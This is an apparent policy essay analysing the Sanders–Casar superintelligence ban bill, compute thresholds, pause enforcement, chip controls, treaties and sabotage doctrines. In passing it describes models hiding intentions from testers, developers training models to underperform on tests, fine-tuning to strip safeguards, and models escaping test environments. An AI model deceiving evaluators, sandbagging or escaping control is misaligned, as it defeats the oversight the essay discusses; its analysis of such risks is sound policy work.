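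Other people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the problem seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the new department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them.

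### Which systems the ban covers

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, by how a system compares with people and by what it could do to them. The sponsors rewrote the first definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary applied its "match or exceed" test "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" and no longer mentions systems that someone could easily modify.

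A system might beat people at mathematics, programming, translation and chess but be hopeless at running a building site or teaching ten-year-olds. The first wording might well ban it, since four fields could count as a broad range, but the second would probably allow it, since four fields fall far short of most of what people do with their minds.

Both wordings leave open which people the system has to beat. An average adult knows little tax law and no Mandarin, so using that person as the standard would ban far more systems than using the best specialist in each field. Congress could settle this by listing the fields, the tests and the comparison group, much as drunk-driving laws set a blood-alcohol limit. But a developer could then avoid the ban by training its model to do badly on the tests.

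The second definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It fits the harm principle better because it concerns danger to other people rather than intelligence itself. But a laboratory cannot test its model for this ability by having it attempt an overthrow, so developers would have to rely on indirect signs.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which seem to be meant as such signs. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion is specific and plainly dangerous, but the deception criterion, read literally, covers a poker program that bluffs and probably many chatbots already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and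 spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want that result. A drafter could avoid it by limiting the criterion to deception that helps a system escape its developers' control.

### What 10²⁵ operations cost

The Standard reports that, for the temporary pause, the bill generally defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust every year.

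An Nvidia H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Real training runs lose much of that capacity while chips wait for data or for one another. Suppose the chips deliver 40% of it. The number of chip-hours needed to reach the threshold is then:

10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million

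If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $18 million. A company with 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and one with 100,000 would take about three days. A university department with 64 would need more than twelve years.

The table applies the same assumptions to some well-known models. The costs cover only chip rental for the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

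| Training run | Operations | H100 chip-hours | Rough cost | Covered by the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $6 million | No |
| The bill's threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 million | $18 million | Just |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | $37 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 million | $67 million | Yes |
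| 100,000 H100s for five months | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 365 million | $0.9 billion | Yes |

OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, so the one above is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The last row roughly matches Fithian's guess about GPT-6 Astra and is probably too low, since newer chips are faster.

The threshold is therefore well below today's frontier. It is about half of what OpenAI probably spent on GPT-4, the model that the 2023 open letter treated as the ceiling, and about a fiftieth of a large run in 2026. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The pause would stop Anthropic and OpenAI, but also companies well behind them that could raise $18 million. It would not stop most universities or startups, presumably as the sponsors intended.

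A developer can stay under a compute threshold and still build a strong model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the result was better than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, for around $650,000.

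The secretary could use the yearly adjustment to follow this decline, but that would mean lowering the threshold until it covers small companies and university laboratories. Raising the threshold would spare them but allow increasingly capable systems. For most researchers, whether the threshold rises or falls therefore matters more than where the bill first sets it.

S. 2938 would require developers to take part in federal testing. The Senate bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and the energy secretary could change the definition only with Congress's approval, according to CongressDocket. A training run that size costs about $175 million, and neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 would reach the threshold. Requiring a vote protects small developers from an official who keeps expanding his own authority, but it could also leave the threshold unchanged for years while AI capabilities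 advance. Congress could let the secretary raise the threshold alone but require a vote to lower it.

### The fine-tuning clause

The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and that developers could not deploy systems they had not yet released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further so that it does a particular job better. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters.

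This costs very little. Engineers estimate training compute as six operations for each of the model's adjustable weights and each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta lets anyone download it. If a hospital trains it further on 10 million tokens, which is about 7.5 million words, the compute is:

6 × 405 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

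That is about one 400,000th of the bill's threshold. On the assumptions above, it takes 17 chip-hours and costs about $43. Even if the hospital used the chips a quarter as efficiently, it would pay less than $200. But the hospital would be modifying a covered system, because the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B puts the model above the threshold. The clause could therefore criminalize work that a graduate student can afford, although it is aimed at some of the richest companies in the world.

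The sponsors have good reasons for such a clause. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so without the clause a lab could obey the ban on new training and still use the whole pause to improve the model it already had. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for about as little as the hospital spends.

The same clause could stop developers from fixing security flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a question that gets a released chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer could put a separate filter in front of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but retraining the model to refuse would count as a modification. A law meant to make AI safer should exempt security fixes, perhaps requiring developers to report each one.

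The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act address part of the problem by counting the compute used to modify a model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This exempts the hospital, but under a pause it would allow labs far too much computing, because a third of the compute for a 2026 training run is many times the bill's threshold.

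A fixed allowance would work better. Letting anyone use up to 10²³ operations to modify a covered model would permit projects costing up to about $175,000 and still stop the labs' largest reinforcement-learning runs. But a compute limit can't separate the hospital from a person removing safeguards, because both need so little compute. Congress would have to prohibit the removal of safeguards itself.

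### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Individuals who recklessly break certain parts of the law could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk explains that this means canceling a company's charter and forcing it to dissolve permanently.

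In criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Suppose an executive's staff warn her of a one-in-ten chance that the next training run will produce a system the law forbids, and she orders the run. If it does, she has been reckless. She might escape conviction under a law that punished only people who knew what they were building, because she thought the run would probably not produce such a system. Recklessness is therefore a suitable standard for a law about risk. But it is fair only if she can tell what the law forbids, and the vagueness of "superintelligence" makes that hard.

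Sanders and Casar compare the bill's 20-year sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law is harsher on someone who makes an atomic weapon, with at least 25 years in prison, but it applies to people who take part knowingly. The bill would allow a slightly shorter sentence for people with a less culpable state of mind, and what it prohibits is much less clearly defined than an atomic weapon.

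Dissolution has a different weakness, which is that officials may hesitate to impose it. When the Justice Department prosecuted Arthur Andersen in 2002 for obstructing the investigation of Enron, the accounting firm collapsed, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors became more reluctant to charge large companies. A lab whose models run in hospitals and government offices might reasonably expect the same reluctance, so the threat of dissolution could deter it less than a daily fine that officials would actually impose.

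### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a law that would slow development without a general pause. In his November essay, Amodei lists five principles for it:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must be able to work inside the labs.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
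5. The government must be able to pace the frontier of AI.

Anthropic had covered much of the first two in a framework it published in June. The Decoder reports that the framework would have required risk reports at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. Someone other than the companies would rate and assign evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The framework would also have given the government authority to block risky models, although Anthropic (2026) said it was more confident about some parts than others.

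The fourth and fifth principles are more restrictive. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train future ones, and the pacing power would let an agency block a release or even an internal training run. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting work and get approval before deployment. Amodei would let the developer go ahead unless the agency stepped in.

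How much the wait would slow a lab depends on how useful its newest model is. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 180 days, and each one lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Without a wait, they do 270 days' worth of work, measured at the old pace, before the next model arrives. With a 75-day wait, they do 75 days at the old pace and 105 days at the faster one:

75 + (105 × 1.5) = 157.5 + 75 = 232.5 days

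The wait would slow the lab by about 14%, or by 28% if each new model tripled the pace of research. The restriction therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help, and a larger effect as they approach recursive self-improvement. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on compute.

A drafter would still have to decide what counts as a new model. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about seven weeks, and a lab could call each improvement a minor update to avoid starting the clock. The law would also need to distinguish training a successor from ordinary programming, because an engineer who asks the new model to fix a fault in data center software is slightly helping to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and a statute would probably need the same exemption.

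Casar and several safety experts consider the principles too weak. The calculation gives them some support, since a 75-day wait in a 180-day cycle could slow a lab by at most 42%, even with a model that made research infinitely fast. People who think nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence want labs to stop before they build it, and a law that delays it by some months doesn't achieve that. They can also argue that the agency would have to notice each dangerous model in time, whereas a general pause would keep development stopped even if the agency noticed nothing.

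The opposite objection is that Amodei trusts the regulator too much. Deciding whether a model is too powerful to contain easily takes judgment, and an official with a grudge could judge one company's models more severely than another's. The Fable 5 order makes this plausible. The worry applies even more to the Sanders and Casar bill, under which an official could hold up a company just by not answering.

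Both objections are fair, and an existing court procedure would partly meet them. A federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. Congress could let the agency stop a training run at once for the same period and then require it to prove its case in court. The government could then act much sooner than under the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would not let it stop anything until it had won its case. The developer would also get a hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June.

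### How a pause could become permanent

A six-month restriction takes away much less freedom than a thirty-year one with otherwise identical wording. One participant in the 2023 written debate on pausing AI thought supporters had paid too little attention to this difference. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end, and thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

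He noticed that past moratoriums tended either to end fairly soon or to become law. Biologists lifted theirs on recombinant DNA within months. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning tests above ground, and bans on human cloning look permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear plants. That same year it decided to close all its nuclear plants, and the last one shut in 2023.

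He gave two reasons to expect an AI pause to last. The first is that many people fear a model might hide its intentions from the researchers who test it. If it can, no test can prove it safe, and a law that demands proof might keep the pause going for decades. The second is the leap in capability that Bostrom also thinks might follow a halt. The longer the pause, the bigger the leap and the more frightening the decision to allow it.

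Safety researchers would do their most useful work first, so the benefits of waiting would probably shrink while the drawbacks kept growing. As training got cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the pause. He feared that a pause of many decades might need something close to a global police state.

His examples illustrate the danger better than his probabilities, which are guesses like everyone else's in this dispute. Germany already had a large movement against nuclear power, and few voters wanted a cloned baby. AI has hundreds of millions of users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies, so the pressure to lift a pause would be much stronger. But companies that a freeze protected from competition might come to support it.

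The Sanders and Casar bill makes the danger worse because its pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by nominating nobody, and the Senate could do so by refusing to confirm anyone. Vacancies have stalled an agency before. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, though nobody had voted to halt the appeals.

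Sanders's other bill, the moratorium on new data centers, has an even less definite end point. It would last until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026), so someone would have to decide whether a later law met that standard.

### Sunsets, reviews and exit conditions

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft includes three-year limits of this kind. The federal testing program in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack.

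A sunset clause ends a restriction on a fixed date, regardless of the danger at that point. If a pause expires on 1 January 2029, it ends that day whether or not researchers have made progress, and labs can spend the pause stockpiling chips. Renewal can also become a habit. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. By contrast, it let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years.

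Whether a pause expires automatically determines which side has to win a vote. As long as the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, 41 senators can block them. If the pause expires automatically, 41 opponents can end it by blocking renewal. If it has no end date, 41 supporters can keep it in place by blocking repeal, and a president who supports it can veto the repeal. Legislators who call a pause temporary should say whether the text makes it expire or leaves it in force until repealed.

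Mandatory review is a gentler option, in which the law stays in force but somebody must regularly examine whether it is still needed. But people can skip a review or treat it as a formality. Since 1976, federal law has required both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency a president has declared, yet for more than forty years they didn't do so. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force.

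Stated exit conditions are the most logical choice in principle because they tie the end of a pause to safety. But a condition can be impossible to meet, as a scientific consensus on superintelligence might be, or easy to fake. The better ones describe something an outsider can observe. For instance, the law might end the pause once independent teams have tried for six months to get a model out of its test environment and failed. That would not prove the model safe or show what people might do with it, but everyone would know whether the condition had been met.

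Congress could combine the three. It might pause training above a published threshold for a year, name the tests in advance, and require an independent body to report the results a month before the pause ends. The pause would expire unless developers had failed the tests and Congress voted for one more year. Someone who expects extinction will object that 41 senators could still block an extension after a failed test. Congress could instead have a failed test extend the pause by six months without a vote, though opponents would then have reason to worry about who ran the tests.

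### The two proposals compared

Amodei has published an outline and Sanders and Casar a bill, so his side of the comparison leaves more for Congress to fill in.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; for the pause, training, modifying and fine-tuning advanced systems and deploying unreleased ones | Frontier models, including their use in building later models |
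| Trigger | The definitions for the ban; 10²⁵ training operations for the pause | A new frontier model for the wait; a danger that is hard to contain for a block |
| Decision-maker | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board | A government agency, drawing on outside evaluators |
| Appeal | Ordinary lawsuits against a federal agency, unless Congress adds something faster | The same, unless Congress adds something faster |
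| End | None for the ban; for the pause, when the department has its staff and rules | 60 to 90 days for each wait; for a block, presumably when the danger is under control |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, a ten-year industry ban, or dissolution of the company | For Congress to set; Anthropic's June framework proposed civil penalties for false statements |

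## Enforcing a halt at home and against other countries

The Sanders and Casar bill, or a law based on Amodei's principles, would slow AI developers only if officials could find out who was training which models. How officials find out also affects freedom. Someone who thinks a halt is justified could still reasonably oppose one that required police to search home computers or an air force to bomb another country.

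### What inspectors would have to watch

Frontier training takes so much equipment that officials could enforce a halt by monitoring the equipment, without interfering with most people. Chip makers would report how many training chips they make and who buys them. Operators of large data centers would let inspectors count the chips and check what they are used for. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent thousands of chips at once, because a developer forbidden to own that many could otherwise rent them.

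In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide verification into checking where a chip is, who is using it and what for. They think governments could have some methods working in about a year.

At present, officials often can't tell where exported chips are. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to track chips over mobile networks, points out that American export controls cover the sale of a chip but not where it ends up. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Investigators in such cases have had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

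The third question is harder, because most large AI chips do both training and inference. Project Rainier, a cluster of roughly 500,000 Amazon chips, both trains Anthropic's Claude models and runs them for customers, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). An inspector who found such a cluster running at full capacity would not know whether it was training a model or serving customers.

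AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Chips could also report how much computing a job used without revealing a company's data, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists attacks and research questions that engineers would have to address first.

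Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, limits on training do little, and governments have to focus on restricting its use, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Monitoring how people use a model is much more intrusive than monitoring a few companies as they build one, so a supporter of civil liberties who expects a halt eventually has some reason to want it early.

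Inspections raise a constitutional question in the United States. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court said it had exempted only four closely regulated industries from the usual rules: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress could argue that frontier data centers belong on that list, but giving operators and cloud customers a quick hearing first would be safer.

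### Why home computers can stay private, for now

A top gaming card performs about 210 trillion operations a second. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it would need about 3,800 years to reach the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill, and nearly 200,000 years to repeat a large 2026 training run. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* therefore expects that governments could monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal effect on consumer hardware.

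That could change as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then seven years from now the card could train a match for today's 10²⁵-operation model in under two years. Ten years from now, it could train a match for a 2026 frontier model in a little over three. The real times would be longer, since one card lacks the memory for a model that size, but thousands of hobbyists could pool their cards. A home-made copy of a 2026 model would add less danger than a new and better model, because the original would still be in use. But the copy would have no filters against misuse.

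A government determined to prevent even this could require phone and laptop makers to change their chips so that the devices can't train AI. A post on Astral Codex Ten raised this possibility, and one reader replied that he did not want hardware that controls what he may do on his own computer. Many people who don't want to train AI would probably agree.

In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This seems exaggerated for the next few years, because Hendrycks would exempt narrow models and let labs keep selling inference, so inspectors would have little reason to look beyond the largest data centers. But Hendrycks set no end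 date, and Hodak could well be right if the pause lasts ten or twenty years and training keeps getting cheaper.

### A pause built into the chips

Fithian's group claims to have a way around most of the surveillance. Its working paper of October 2026 proposes a "hardwired" pause:

1. Governments find and register the chips that can already train frontier models.
2. They stop factories from making more.
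3. Factories make inference-only chips instead.
4. As these arrive, governments retire the old chips. Until then, inspectors verify that nobody is training on them.

An inference-only chip would run trained models but restrict the operations needed to train them. When a model answers a question, the chip passes numbers forward through fixed weights. Training also requires working backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then storing the new values. In the strictest version of such a chip, the manufacturer builds one model's weights into the circuits, where software cannot alter them.

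Such chips exist, though only for small models so far. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites one made by Taalas that contains an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Taalas says it produces up to 17,000 tokens a second. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three people who helped write the plan, explains that few companies want a chip tied to one model while better models appear every few months, and that a pause would remove this drawback.

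Governments could enforce the plan through a handful of suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian told Nautilus that businesses keep records of the chips they have already bought because they want the tax deductions. An evader would also have to train on a huge number of chips for months or years while persuading the world that the chips were doing ordinary inference. The three authors concede that officials may never detect someone training a small model on one computer, but consider this harmless.

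This answers Hodak persuasively on surveillance, but the plan also gives officials considerable control over what people may run. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, said the chips could be made to run only approved models. Whoever approves models could then reject one for its politics, and users could not download another instead. A drafter could avoid much of this by banning chips capable of training without requiring approval of each model, although the most secure chips, which have the weights built in, would still make it hard to change models.

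Either the United States or China could end the pause by withdrawing and ordering training chips again. Factories would need time to make the chips, so the other side would have some warning, and a president could not restart the race immediately by signing an order. This durability is the plan's main attraction, but it is also a democratic drawback, since voters who changed their minds might wait years for new chips.

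The three authors also admit that countries might keep cheating unless inspectors count existing chips thoroughly, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. They would let scientists use chips capable of training AI for declared, transparent research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Scientists outside the preserves would lose a good deal of freedom, and the people running the preserves would control access to a whole field.

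### Whether the pause could last ten years

The group thinks its pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That condition is a large one. Imagine that a government hides 10,000 H100 chips and wants to train a model with ten times the compute of a large 2026 run, or 5.2 × 10²⁷ operations. At the start of the pause this would take:

5.2 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 billion seconds, or 42 years

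The table shows how long the same result would take if somebody started later with the same chips.

| Start of the secret run | If efficiency triples every year | If it triples every two years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 42 years | 42 years |
| After 3 years | 1.5 years | 8 years |
| After 5 years | 2 months | 2.7 years |
| After 10 years | 6 hours | 2 months |

The six-hour figure is not credible, because trends rarely continue for that long and researchers without large clusters could not test their ideas at full scale. But servers with 10,000 such chips cost very roughly what the owner of Earthmade allegedly diverted. If inspectors took three months to notice a secret run and the rival took another six months to respond, the pause would become risky after about seven years under the slower assumption and less than four years under the faster one.

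*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Countries that honor a pause may keep adding chips for ordinary use, which shortens the time a country would need to cheat. Inference-only chips would help a great deal, but they would not stop people from finding more efficient training methods. To maintain a pause for the full ten years, governments might have to restrict research papers as well as chips, and an American court would be least likely to accept the restriction on papers.

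### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If dangerous AI ever became cheap enough to train at home, governments would face the problem Nick Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Someone would have used it to destroy a city, and others would have followed.

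Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, police can't prevent most crimes, no world authority can make countries cooperate, and some of the world's billions of people always want to do terrible things. Leaving it would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

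Bostrom imagines that everyone wears an ironically named "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit constantly. Software flags suspicious behavior, and officers watch the feed and send police if necessary. Bostrom claims that a vulnerable world would give us a reason for such measures, but that other reasons might outweigh it, and he doesn't recommend the scheme.

Critics think such enforcement could be more dangerous than what it is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last for a very long time, because no free country would remain to compete with it or shelter its opponents. He put the chance of one lasting at least a thousand years at about 5%, though he admitted this was a guess, and he warned that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to build it. Mistakes would be a problem even under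 honest rulers. If the tags wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, police would visit about 8,000 innocent people a day.

The hypothesis gives little support for using mass surveillance to enforce a halt today, because frontier training, unlike making a weapon from glass and metal, is not something anyone can do. It is more relevant to how a halt should end. Governments may never need to watch everyone if developers use the time to find defenses against dangerous models. Otherwise, a long halt might lead to the police state that one participant in the 2023 debate feared.

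### What one country owes people in another

An American law binds people in America, most of whom can vote on it. American sanctions or airstrikes would affect people in China, who have no vote on them. But a Chinese training run might also expose Americans to a risk they can't vote on.

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. The philosopher Robert Goodin later pointed out that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle, taken seriously, would give everybody on Earth a vote on nearly everything. Others prefer a narrower version that gives a say only to the people a law coerces.

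On the broad version, neither Washington nor Beijing may decide alone to build superintelligence or to forbid it, since building it could kill people in Kenya and Peru and forbidding it might deny them medicines. On the narrow version, people abroad have grounds to object to a foreign blockade or strike but not to a foreign training run, which seems wrong if the run could kill them. No world electorate exists, so in practice a state probably has more authority to stop its own developers from endangering foreigners than to stop foreign developers from endangering it.

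International law gives people some protection against risks created in other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. By analogy, a country might owe its neighbors protection from an AI agent that escapes and attacks their hospitals. The rule would be much harder to apply to extinction, because the evidence for that risk falls well short of clear and convincing, and no tribunal would exist afterwards to hear a claim.

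### A treaty

A treaty is the least coercive way to extend a halt to other countries, since each state agrees to its own restrictions. The most ambitious draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, make the case for it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose the systems' goals precisely. They conclude that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and everyone would die, no matter who had built it.

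Most critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accept that AI poses some danger, but not that extinction is nearly certain. Developers already find and correct bad behavior in weaker models, and Amodei hopes to learn enough from these models to make the next ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method can work on every system too weak to overpower people, then fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second try. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this disagreement. The book has nonetheless influenced legislators. Casar came to fear extinction after reading it, according to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

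MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small secret cluster would be nearly useless at first. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or training cheaper. These restrictions would help with the problem in the table above, but they make the treaty far more illiberal than a limit on chips alone.

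In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's authors, says it has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Any country that stays out is therefore a serious problem.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that such treaties fail. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect with five recognized nuclear powers, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. In Free Beacon's view, American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. That may be true, but the treaty's record is better than this count suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. The better objection is that the world has survived nine nuclear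 powers, while Yudkowsky believes one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

An AI treaty could resemble the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *AI Breakout Time* proposes to limit AI in the same way, so that other countries always have time to react. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. *AI Breakout Time* blames the deal's collapse on politics, not its design, but a pause on AI would depend on the same sort of politics.

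### Export controls and sanctions

A country that can't get a treaty can still refuse to sell foreign developers what they need. This is fairly easy to justify, because nobody has a right to buy another country's chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that the officials behind the policy expected models to improve rapidly as developers used more computing power.

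Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* argues that looser export controls may make sense if superintelligence is not close. The US administration has already let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Export controls can also make a treaty harder to reach. Washington could offer to ease them in exchange for a pause, but they encourage China to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, it would have little reason to accept.

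Sanctions go further, since they punish a country for what it does within its borders. They mostly hurt people who don't make the decisions, which is especially hard to justify when those people can't vote their government out. They also often fail. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions successful in about a third of the twentieth-century cases they studied. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 cases they had counted as successes and accepted only five. No democracy has much hope of using sanctions to make China give up a technology it regards as essential to its security.

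### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected that if a state came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying on the project, then covertly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. If every state knew this would happen, none would try for dominance.

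Sabotaging a rival's AI project can look attractive because it needs no trust and no world government. The deterrence researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when a spy may not know whether a training run will produce a superintelligence or just a better chatbot. A state that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project or wait too long.

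Sabotage also causes shorter delays than people often suppose. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon had more than before. A developer whose model had escaped or whose weights had been copied abroad could continue elsewhere. A lab that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its work, which would make accidents more likely and treaty inspections harder. Hendrycks's call for a pause in 2026 suggests that he does not think deterrence is enough either.

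### Airstrikes on data centers

Yudkowsky published the best-known argument for force in *Time* on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down every large cluster, track all chips sold, and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the other countries to fear war less than a breach of the moratorium. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction.

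Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes or private violence. He has said he meant conventional strikes by states to enforce an agreement, and he opposes individuals attacking labs. His view is ordinary in one sense, since every law ultimately rests on force, but he would use that force against a country that has not accepted the law.

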